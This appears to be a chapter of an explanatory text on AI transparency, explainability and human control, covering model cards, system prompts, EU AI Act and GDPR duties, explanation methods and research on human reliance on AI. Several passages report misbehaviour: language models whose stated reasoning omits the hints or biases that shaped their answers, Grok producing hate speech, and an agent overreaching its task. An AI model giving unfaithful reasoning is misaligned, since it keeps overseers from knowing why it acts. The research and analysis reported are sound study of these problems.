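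Availability here means what people believe is available. A model card is a short document in which developers describe a model's intended uses, test results and limits, and a system card does the same for a whole AI system. Many of these documents are public, but a builder and an end-user of the same chatbot could give different answers about availability because only the builder has seen its system card. An end-user who has never heard of such a document cannot use it, but raising awareness would be only part of the remedy, because end-users who knew about system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders. Smith and colleagues also cite an audit of more than 32,000 model cards that found the information uneven and often lacking.

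The size of a gap is less informative than its precision suggests. A rating of 4 out of 5 is converted to 75, so the gap is zero when everyone rates a feature 4 and three quarters of them have it, even though a quarter go without. The measure also excludes people who answered "don't know", who are arguably the worst served. Of the 400 respondents, 121 could not say whether independent audits of their tool were available, and 112 could not say whether information on training data was. It would be safer to rely on the comparison between groups than on any single number.

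Recruitment could have distorted even that comparison. According to the main text, the researchers found builders mostly through Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants, but an appendix lists their own professional networks as the main source. The numbers fit the appendix better. The networks supplied 110 respondents, at least 54 of whom were not policymakers. Many of those 54 were probably builders, because the researchers recruited end-users mainly on Prolific. Builders who know AI transparency researchers are probably more likely than the average builder to have heard of model cards. The sample was also young, English-speaking and concentrated in the United States and South Africa. Still, recruitment alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 40 percentage points in awareness of model cards.

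What people want also depends on the task. All respondents first imagined asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is and picked the three most useful additions to its answer. End-users then did the same for a question about a headache that had lasted four hours. The share who chose a statement of usage limits rose from 12% to 44%.

Some of this rise may be due to the wording. In the first scenario, the statement said that the system was only for study support and not for final academic claims, which is a strange caveat for a fact about the north pole. In the health scenario, it told people not to rely on the system for diagnosis and to consult a medical professional, which is useful advice regardless. There is a similar problem with the scenario in which builders chose between models for a customer chatbot. The share who picked at least one feature about how organisations build or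 govern the system rose from 56% to 77%, but the list no longer included the AI label or the chatbot's instructions, so some builders had to pick other features.

In their scenario, policymakers judged a chatbot's answer about transparency standards, and their choices hardly shifted towards audits or documentation. Smith and colleagues suspect the policymakers were still acting as users, because they were assessing an answer rather than making a regulatory decision. If so, designers need to know what people are trying to do as well as what their job is.

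The researchers also held a focus group with 20 end-users. The participants listed what they wanted to know about AI systems, then read stories about misleading AI output, such as a chatbot that dismissed the symptoms of a heart attack. They voted on which features would have helped and which they saw in practice. They asked for sources, confidence scores and everyday explanations, and wanted to know where their data went. One asked about the companies, "Who is going to hold them responsible?" Participants like this one would presumably be disappointed by a chatbot that attached sources to every sentence but gave no information about the company behind it.

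Smith and colleagues recommend starting with features that all groups lack, especially confidence indicators. Their survey gave the example of a chatbot answer labelled 96% confident. Users like such a number, but it helps them only if about 96% of the answers with that label are right. A developer who adds the label without checking this would supply the missing feature but leave users worse informed.

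### Chatbots' hidden instructions

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that developers use to set a chatbot's role, tone and limits. These instructions take precedence over what the user types. Most companies keep them confidential, and some instruct the chatbot not to reveal them.

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives an example of what outsiders can learn when a company publishes its system prompts. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok adopted racist personas and produced hate speech. Its developer, xAI, blamed unauthorised changes to the system prompt. Because xAI publishes Grok's prompts, the researchers could follow edits over a single week, including the removal of an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

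Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts, sorted their contents into seven topics and surveyed 109 English-speaking users about them. Of these users, 68% definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts, and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when the chatbot gives legal or medical advice or refuses an innocent request. About 73% of the users also accepted security risks as a valid argument against publishing the prompts, and 57% accepted the potential for misuse.

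Participants most often preferred to see the full prompt in a settings menu, where people go looking for information, but a summary at the start of a new chat. Most also wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it without restriction. One participant said they would not feel confident about how their changes would affect the quality of the output.

Respondents give up nothing by saying yes to more information, so the total of 89% should be compared with a result where they had to choose. Smith and colleagues' north pole scenario allows a rough comparison, because respondents could pick only three features. In that scenario, 17% chose the system prompt, and in the headache scenario only 9% of end-users did. So nearly everyone may want to be able to see the system prompt, while few consider it a priority. This would be a good reason to put it in the settings rather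 than in the conversation.

Even a reader who understands the whole prompt may not predict the chatbot's behaviour correctly. Neumann and colleagues point out that models often fail to follow their system prompts, especially in long conversations or when the instructions are complex. They propose "prompt cards" that would explain what the instructions are for and whom they serve, with a short summary for most users and details for those who want them. Auditors would also need test results, because a prompt only shows what the developer asked the model to do.

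### Two kinds of duty in the AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act specifies who transparency is for and what purpose it serves, which most principles don't. It requires providers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately (European Commission, *Article 13*).

"Sufficiently" has meaning here only in relation to the purpose. A provider could test it by showing caseworkers 50 outputs and checking whether they draw the right conclusions, but the article sets no pass mark. Because a deployer is usually an organisation, someone must also decide whether the relevant reader is the caseworker, the manager or a data scientist. Most of the European harmonised standards that might settle such questions are still missing.

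The article is more definite about the instructions that must come with the system. They must always cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and measures for human oversight. Providers must describe the system's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and include information that helps to explain its output only "where applicable". An error rate for parents, which turned out to be the most important fact about Smart Check, would therefore be required only "when appropriate". The instructions must also be "concise" and "complete", and providers may find it hard to be both for the same reader.

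Article 13 requires providers to inform deployers, not claimants. Amsterdam would have been both provider and deployer of Smart Check, so the article would have required the city to inform its own staff. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. The benefits office will have to give that notice once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

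Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, contains narrower duties. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, and must mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way. Deployers must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and must disclose deep fakes and some AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. The chatbot duty concerns a single fact that people must learn by their first interaction, so an inspector can check it by opening the chatbot and looking for the notice.

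Even this duty needs interpretation, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) devote several pages to it. A notice buried in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or stating that the system "uses LLMs". One notice at the start will usually do, but AI companions and systems that give financial or health advice will probably need to repeat it.

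The exceptions are harder to apply. Providers need not inform people if the interaction with AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". In its guidelines, the European Commission wants to limit this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers would qualify, but a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal would not. The guidelines also expect AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, to disclose on whose behalf they act, although the article itself doesn't mention this. The guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice may eventually disagree with them. Companies that misinterpret the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

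Disputes about the chatbot duty therefore concern borderline cases, such as the robotic pet, while almost everyone can recognise a clear breach. Under Article 13, two competent people could disagree about an ordinary case. The chatbot duty is narrower and easier to enforce, but it protects people from fewer harms. A claimant who uses the benefits office's chatbot must be told that it is AI. The model that selects files for investigation can do far more harm, but the duty doesn't cover it because it doesn't interact with the claimant.

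Smith and colleagues object to calling rules like Article 50 transparency legislation, because the name suggests that lawmakers have dealt with the problem, and they prefer "disclosure". In their survey, about a third of policymakers chose knowing that an output is AI-generated as one of the two things that matter most to them, compared with only 13–15% of end-users and builders. The objection to the name is fair, but the survey is less useful for judging the value of the duty, because it asked people about AI tools they were knowingly using. Article 50 mainly protects people who don't know that AI is involved, like the woman in a focus group story who nearly set out for her parents' city because an AI-generated image of a huge snowbank there alarmed her.

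### Objections to transparency as an ideal

The best-known critique of the transparency ideal, *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018), sets out ten limitations. Its general complaint is that people equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Some of the limitations have already come up: experts may be unable to understand a system even with full access, and professionals may decide what outsiders get to see.

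One objection to transparency is that it leaves individuals to find the information, understand it and act on it. Claimants who are in debt and facing an investigation are badly placed to do this. This is a strong argument against relying on notices and published documents alone. The usual reply is to give some of the work to auditors, journalists or regulators, though somebody then has to pay them and give them access.

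Disclosure can also hide an important fact if an organisation releases so much material that readers never find it. The organisation can then cite the volume as proof of its honesty. Defenders of transparency can answer that this organisation does not meet the four-place definition, because it has not made the relevant fact available to the people who need it. That answer works only if someone tests what readers find, as in the reading test for the claimant's letter.

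Transparency can also do harm. Publishing individual files would expose claimants, and publishing exact thresholds might help people evade them. Ananny and Crawford also warn against treating complete secrecy and complete openness as the only options. The four places are useful here because the office can give claimants their own files, give a regulator the thresholds and publish the error rates. Each decision will disappoint somebody, and an office could use security as an excuse for secrecy, so an outsider should review what it withholds.

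Systems also change, but a model card describes only one version. A company can rewrite a chatbot's instructions several times in a week, as happened with Grok. Dated versions and a public log of changes would deal with much of this problem. Neumann and colleagues recommend that companies record who changed a prompt, what they changed, when and why.

The objection about power is the hardest to answer. Ananny and Crawford argue that transparency achieves little if the people who learn of a wrong cannot act on it, and that an organisation without shame can carry on as before. Information is often necessary for change, and the journalists could not have shown the pattern in Smart Check's errors without the city's data. But the objection still stands, because somebody must also have the authority to make the organisation answer for what the data reveal.

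## Explainability: giving reasons a person can use

People who think a decision about them is wrong usually want to know the reasons for it, but a lender that refuses a loan could give different kinds of reasons. It could show how its model calculates a score, report which of the applicant's details lowered the score most, or argue that refusing people with such a score is sensible. Designers may call any of these an explanation, so an applicant can receive one kind but still want another.

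### Models, explanations and justifications

A model is interpretable if a person can follow its calculation from the inputs to the output. A short decision tree is interpretable, and so is a form on which a clerk adds up points. The explainable boosting machine that Amsterdam chose for Smart Check comes close. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, though somebody may have to describe the calculation in words for readers who don't want to work through the arithmetic.

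For models too large for anyone to follow, developers use after-the-fact explanations, in which a second algorithm analyzes the model and produces a simpler account of its behavior. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, find it ironic that developers deal with one complex system by adding another. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, and a local one explains a single output. Common local explanations include contributions, which divide a score among the inputs, and counterfactuals, which describe a change to the inputs that would have led to a different result.

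An after-the-fact explanation can misdescribe the model, especially if it describes a simpler proxy that developers built to imitate the model. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) suggests testing explanations by running the real system on hypothetical cases. If an explanation attributes a low credit score to a missed payment, the lender can remove the missed payment from the data, run the model again and see whether the score changes. A counterfactual that developers found by running the model itself has already passed this test.

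A justification is a reason the decision was right, or at least acceptable. Martens and colleagues point out that asking why the system denied someone credit is different from asking why that person is not creditworthy. A model can predict defaults from details that do not cause them. An accurate explanation may even show that a decision was unjustified, as when the explanation for a refusal is "the model deducted 40 points because you are a woman". An organisation can also find a respectable justification for a decision that its model reached on other grounds.

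### One refusal, several answers

Suppose a lender uses the following formula and approves anyone who reaches 600 points:

Score = 500 + 10 × years at address − 60 × missed payments + 0.03 × monthly income in euros

An applicant with 2 years at the address, 1 missed payment and an income of €2,000 scores 500 + 20 − 60 + 60 = 520, so the lender refuses.

To calculate contributions, the lender has to compare the applicant with somebody. A reference applicant with 5 years at the address, no missed payments and an income of €2,500 would score 625. The applicant's shorter time at the address contributes −30 points, the missed payment −60 and the lower income −15. Together they account for the full 105-point difference.

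A counterfactual describes a change that would give the applicant the missing 80 points. With no missed payment and two more years at the address, the score would be 600. Eight more years at the address would also be enough, as would an income of about €4,667. All three are true, but they suggest different actions. The first is poor advice because nobody can undo a missed payment, but an applicant who never missed one can learn from it which record to dispute.

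| Answer | Whom it serves | What that person can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The formula and its test results | Developer | Find a wrong weight or a badly chosen input |
| Contributions of −30, −60 and −15 | Loan officer | Check the most important input against the file |
| The data used, and changes that would have led to approval | Applicant | Correct an error, contest the refusal or plan a new application |
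| The formula, the stored inputs and the lender's grounds for each weight | Court | Check whether the explanation is true and the rule lawful |

Even in this simple case, the lender has some choice of explanation. It could compare the applicant with someone who has 1 year at the address, 1 missed payment and an income of €3,000, and who scores 540. Relative to that person, the applicant gains 10 points for the address and loses 30 for income. The missed payment contributes nothing, because both people have one. The formula and the refusal are the same as before, but the applicant would now think income was the only problem.

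Contributions become harder to define when inputs interact, because they can depend on the order in which the inputs are changed. Suppose the lender deducts 120 points for a missed payment if the person has lived at the address for less than three years. The applicant then scores 460, which is 165 points below the original reference applicant. If the lender starts from the reference applicant and changes the address first, that lowers the score by 30 points and the missed payment lowers it by another 120. If the lender changes the missed payment first, that takes off 60 points and the address takes off 90.

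SHAP, a popular explanation method, deals with this by using Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over all possible orders. The address then contributes −60 points, the missed payment −90 and income −15. This is a reasonable convention, but it would take an applicant some effort to understand what −90 means. With many inputs, the software usually has to approximate the averages. Martens and colleagues warn that two runs on the same data and model can then identify different inputs as important.

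### Who asks for which reasons

The table matches answers to job titles, which is convenient but crude. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), Harini Suresh and colleagues proposed describing people by what they know and what they are trying to do. A statistician whose loan application is rejected may understand the formula better than the loan officer, but still needs to know which record to dispute.

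Markus Langer and colleagues took a related view the same year in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence?* They distinguished users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators, and argued that an explanation should give each group the understanding it needs to pursue its own interests. An accurate and clear explanation can therefore fail if it serves an interest the reader doesn't have.

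These interests can also conflict. Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanations, including increasing acceptance of a system and revealing its errors. A manager who wants staff to accept the lender's model will probably prefer explanations that make its scores look sensible, while a developer looking for errors needs explanations that make a score look absurd. Applicants gain little from the explanations the manager prefers unless the scores really are sensible.

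One person can have several of these interests. Winikoff and colleagues cite an interview study in which people took the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles other than their own. The loan officer may want contributions while checking a file and a counterfactual when the applicant calls later. A system that assigned one type of explanation to each login would serve this officer badly.

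Guidelines give designers little help with these choices. Winikoff and colleagues note that the assessment list accompanying the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines has only two questions on explainability: whether developers explained the system's decisions to users, and whether they keep asking users if they understand. Their own, more specific scoresheet records how reliable the explanations are and why, whether users can ask follow-up questions, and which types of question the system can answer.

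Someone refused a loan might ask why the system refused, why it didn't approve, what would happen if one detail changed or how to obtain approval. A less common question is which changes would leave the result the same. In the example, the loan would still be refused if the applicant's income doubled to €4,000, because the score would rise only to 580. An applicant considering a second job to qualify for the loan would find this useful to know.

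The lender could require every refusal letter to list the data used and at least two changes that would have led to approval, including at least one the applicant could realistically make. Before sending the letter, the lender would rerun the model with each change to confirm that it leads to approval. A reading test like the one for the claimant's letter would show whether applicants know what to do next.

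### The refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman in Austria, called CK in court papers, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she could not afford it. CK asked for the reasons under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

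Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person explicitly consents. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

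CK could demand this from Dun & Bradstreet even though the phone company made the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains that an earlier judgment, SCHUFA in 2023, had already established that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about a contract. Without that rule, Dun & Bradstreet could have referred CK to the phone company, which probably knew little about how the model worked.

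The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to say more because of trade secrets. In 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the law. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which was not enough to understand how it had arrived at the score.

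CK had won but still had no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided the company had already done enough. CK challenged this before Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could verify this information, the expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after.

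The Vienna court had good reason to want verification, because there were clear indications that Dun & Bradstreet had given CK false information. The information included a score that suggested a very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had treated CK as unable to pay €10 a month. Even a clear explanation of that score would therefore not have explained the actual assessment.

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and must let them understand which of their data the company used. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), they should also understand how the company used these data. A company cannot avoid this duty by arguing that its system is too complex.

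Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. The CJEU derived the standard from the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. The court suggested that in a case like CK's it could be enough to say how far a change in the data would have altered the result, which is a counterfactual or something very like one.

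The Court probably did not have the lender example's three-term formula in mind when it rejected complex formulas. Most applicants could use that formula with a sentence or two of explanation. For a model with 400 inputs, the company would have to select a few counterfactuals. The judgment does not specify how, so the company could choose those the applicant can act on or those that reflect least badly on the company.

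The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a business secret. A company that considers information secret must hand it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to pass on. Even a short explanation can reveal a business secret. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank reveals its threshold by telling an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have led to approval.

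This arrangement gives the applicant and the court different explanations of the same score, much as in the table above. It also lets someone outside the company check whether the explanation is true. But this check happens only if the dispute gets far enough, and CK's question about a €10 contract went through an authority, two Austrian courts and a city administration before it reached the CJEU.

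### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. People can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers the high-risk uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

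| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions, including scores on which another company draws strongly | Decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a person decides |
| Required effect | Legal or similarly significant | Legal or similarly significant, and harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights in the person's own view |
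| Who must explain | The controller, which decides why and how to use personal data | The deployer |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Trade secrets | An authority or court weighs the interests | No specific rule in the article |

The difference matters most where a caseworker makes the final decision. In the benefits office, a model selects files and a person decides whether to investigate, so the office could argue that the decision isn't solely automated and that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, but the claimant would still have to show that the decision to investigate had a sufficiently serious effect.

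It is less clear how much the claimant would learn. "The model gave your file a high score, and a caseworker then decided to investigate" describes the system's role, but it leaves out some of the "main elements of the decision" if these include the inputs that raised the score. Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual written for Austria's social affairs ministry, says the article gives no detailed instructions on what companies must provide. It also argues that a credit agency would probably count as a deployer and so would have to explain its own scores.

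It is also unclear when people can start using the right to an explanation. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A deployer could reasonably argue that until then there is no high-risk system to explain.

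The GDPR rules could also change. The European Commission proposed amending Article 22, but a draft compromise in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) by the digital rights group EDRi.

### Whether explanations improve reliance

Explanations are supposed to help users notice when a system is wrong. Many experiments have tested whether they reduce overreliance, which is when people accept wrong outputs. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of overreliance because it can rise even when users accept more wrong outputs. Suppose an AI makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, users accept 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Rejecting the other 10 wrong ones also gives them the correct answer, so they get 70 correct answers in total. With explanations,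 they accept 72 right ones and 15 wrong ones, and get 77 correct answers.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using an AI about as accurate as their participants. People judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They did better with the AI's help than without it, but adding explanations didn't improve their performance beyond showing them the AI's answer and confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right.

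In another 2021 experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 participants to replace ingredients in meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some received a suggestion and an explanation at once. To make others think first, the researchers had them choose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or click to see it. These obstacles reduced overreliance on the AI compared with simple explanations, but participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

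Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that people ignore explanations when checking them takes too much effort. Their 2023 paper, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations made little difference to overreliance in easy mazes, which people could solve by themselves, but reduced it in hard ones, where following a highlighted route took much less effort than finding one.

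Doctors often have no such easy check. In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate without AI. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when images explained which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced it. The researchers also used deliberately biased models, for example one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

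Sunnie Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models in 2025. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased their reliance on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

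The maze and language model results both suggest that an explanation helps when it gives people something they can easily check. The loan officer can look up a missed payment in a minute, so they will probably catch a wrong record. Judging whether a missed payment deserves a deduction of 60 points requires analysing thousands of past loans, and an explanation of one refusal will hardly help with that. The maze results are the more artificial of the two, because a path is either open or blocked, while few reasons for refusing credit are as easy to verify.

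A lender could therefore run a trial with planted errors and count how many errors officers catch with and without explanations. It should separately count how many correct scores they reject. Asking officers whether they find the explanations helpful would be easier, but Buçinca's ratings suggest that their answers could favour the wrong design.

### Reasons written by a language model

The reasons a language model gives for an answer need not reflect what led to it, because the model produces them in the same way as its other text. Their fluency still makes the model seem easier to explain than a credit score. To test the stated reasons, researchers change something in the prompt that affects the answer and check whether the reasons mention it.

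In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models prompts that biased them toward particular answers. In one version, they arranged the examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. Such biases lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers and hardly ever mentioned the bias.

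Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can still leave out what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this by adding hints about the answer to the prompts. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the figures for newer ones could be quite different. But the experiment shows why developers need to measure how often the reasoning mentions such influences instead of relying on how convincing it sounds.

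How much this matters depends on what the reasons are for. If a model writes a mathematical proof, a reader can check each step, so the text works as a justification whatever led the model to it. But if a model recommends refusing a loan and cites low income, the applicant needs to know whether income made the difference or their surname did. A lender that only passed on the model's account could not show that it had explained the procedure "actually applied". It would have to change the surname, run the model again several times, and compare the results.

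### Explanation instead of disclosure

A legal objection to explainability is that organisations can offer explanations instead of disclosing the model, its training data or its test results. Outsiders could search those materials for whatever interests them, but the organisation under scrutiny decides what its explanations contain. It can keep the model secret and still appear open, and the people who receive the explanations cannot independently check them.

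The technical problems above make this worse. Several explanations can fit one output, so an organisation can choose among them, and a proxy may not follow the real model closely. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that tells an applicant to earn more, stay longer in a job and borrow less, but deliberately withholds another true counterfactual, that a man with the same details would have got the loan. The bank's letter is accurate, but it omits the reason that would win the applicant a discrimination case.

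Supporters of explanations can reply that disclosure also fails ordinary applicants, as it failed the borrowers who could not read the lender's published code. CK needed a short, truthful account of the assessment, which a file of model weights would not have provided. This is a good reply to anyone who wants disclosure alone, but it does not answer the objection to explanations that replace disclosure altogether.

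The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment deals with part of the problem by letting an authority or court demand the material behind an explanation, even if the company wants to keep that material secret. But an applicant who receives a plausible letter may never complain, and a selective letter is the least likely to prompt a complaint. Article 86 is even weaker because it contains no procedure for checking what the deployer says.

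Using an interpretable model would avoid much of the difficulty, since the model would be its own explanation. For some uses, such as predicting reoffending, researchers have found that simple models do about as well as opaque ones. A lender whose model has only three inputs can't justify an opaque model on grounds of accuracy. For images or free text, opaque models are often much better, and a hospital might reasonably prefer a more accurate diagnosis that nobody can fully explain.

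If an organisation does use an opaque model, the objection is a good reason to make sure outsiders can check its explanations. The lender would have to keep the model version, the applicant's data and the explanation it sent, so that an auditor could rerun the case and look for reasons the letter left out. The auditor could also rerun a sample of cases that nobody complained about, changing only the applicant's sex.

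## Human control: what a person must be able to do

Human control requires the power to change a decision as well as an understanding of it. A caseworker, for example, may know why a model flagged a file but have no way to remove the flag. Human oversight is one way to provide this power. An organisation assigns people to monitor a system and gives them the means to disregard, override or stop it.

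### Four readings of control

People who call for human control can have quite different arrangements in mind.

| Reading | Who tends to mean it | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each decision | Critics of autonomous weapons; professionals who use a model for advice | A caseworker decides on every flagged file |
| A person monitors the system and can intervene | Developers, operators and safety regulators | A supervisor watches the selections and can suspend the model |
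| An affected person can obtain human review | Claimants, borrowers and data protection lawyers | An official reconsiders a selection when the claimant asks |
| An institution decides whether to use the system at all | Advocacy groups and elected bodies | The city council votes on the model |

These associations are loose, but they show up in disputes. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a dispute about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves once launched. Critics such as Peter Asaro insist that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to deploy the weapon.

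Road regulators disagree in a similar way. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) found that most states regulate only manual control of automated vehicles, while California and some others combine remote control with design requirements.

The professionals who oversee AI usually think in terms of individual cases. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) interviewed recruiters and bankers, who saw their contribution as judging each applicant's particular situation. They wanted guidance on when to override the AI but were unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines. The AI experts and policymakers in the same project cared more about monitoring results across many decisions.

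An office can meet one interpretation of human control but not the others. Amsterdam's caseworkers made the final decision on files that Smart Check flagged, but this did not satisfy the Participation Council, which wanted the city to stop the project.

The UK government's recent call for human control leaves most of this open. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed four international guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) defines the guardrail on control as AI doing "what we want" and people being able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. This sounds like monitoring. But Burnham also wants elected governments to shape AI's future, which is closer to the institutional reading, and in the transcript published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*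 (Byrne, 2026), the demand is for "control at every level".

Burnham was mainly worried about AI systems that build their successors without human involvement. Suppose AI agents at a company propose 10,000 changes a day to the code for its next model. If a person has to approve each change, 20 reviewers working eight hours a day have just under a minute for each. If people only need to be able to step in, a few of them can watch a dashboard. If governments decide, the company has to ask permission before it starts. It is also unclear whether "we" means the company, its customers or the public. Companies could therefore all endorse the guardrail and build very different systems, though it would be unfair to expect a specification already, since Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation.

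### Tracking: the system responds to the right reasons

The best-known theory of what makes control meaningful comes from the weapons debate. Many governments agreed that weapons should remain under "meaningful human control", but policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, and phrased them as design requirements.

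Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven began with a theory of responsibility for everyday actions by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in danger outside, recognise an excellent reason to help and still be unable to leave the house. Staying inside comes from the agoraphobic person's own mind, but the process behind it does not respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act, so the system has to respond to reasons too.

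A system satisfies the tracking condition if its behaviour would change when the relevant human reasons, or the facts that matter to them, changed. Good past performance is not enough to show this. In one example, a classifier distinguished photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but it did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

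The benefits office's model could have the same defect. Suppose the office treats several recent addresses as suspicious because some applicants report false moves to hide a partner's income. An applicant who has moved three times to escape a violent partner would get the same score, even though that reason for suspicion doesn't apply.

Designers can improve tracking by changing where the system operates. A car that handles cyclists badly could remain under control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. The office could likewise send applications from people in emergency housing straight to a caseworker.

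Tracking doesn't determine which people's reasons count, or which of their reasons do. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) distinguishes four levels of reasons for partly automated cars: moral (such as obeying traffic rules), strategic (going home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering). A car could steer exactly as the driver wishes and still break the speed limit.

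*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track the immediate reasons perfectly but fail to track the more distant ones. This can happen more easily with AI agents. If a caseworker tells an agent to close all incomplete applications, it might close every one, including those of people whose documents the office had lost.

Researchers also disagree about whether a system can be under meaningful human control while it pursues wrong goals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that it can. Their example is a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander is plainly to blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes the opposing argument that a system must respond to the reasons people ought to have, regardless of the reasons they actually have. Santoni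 de Sio and van den Hoven's narrower view seems more useful to a designer because it separates the question of who controls a model from the question of whether the model is fair. But it also means that an office can't defend a model merely by showing that people control it.

### Tracing: somebody understands it and will answer for it

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses a system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

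The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to their decision to drink before driving. With automated systems, responsibility may trace back to another person, such as an engineer who designed a misleading display.

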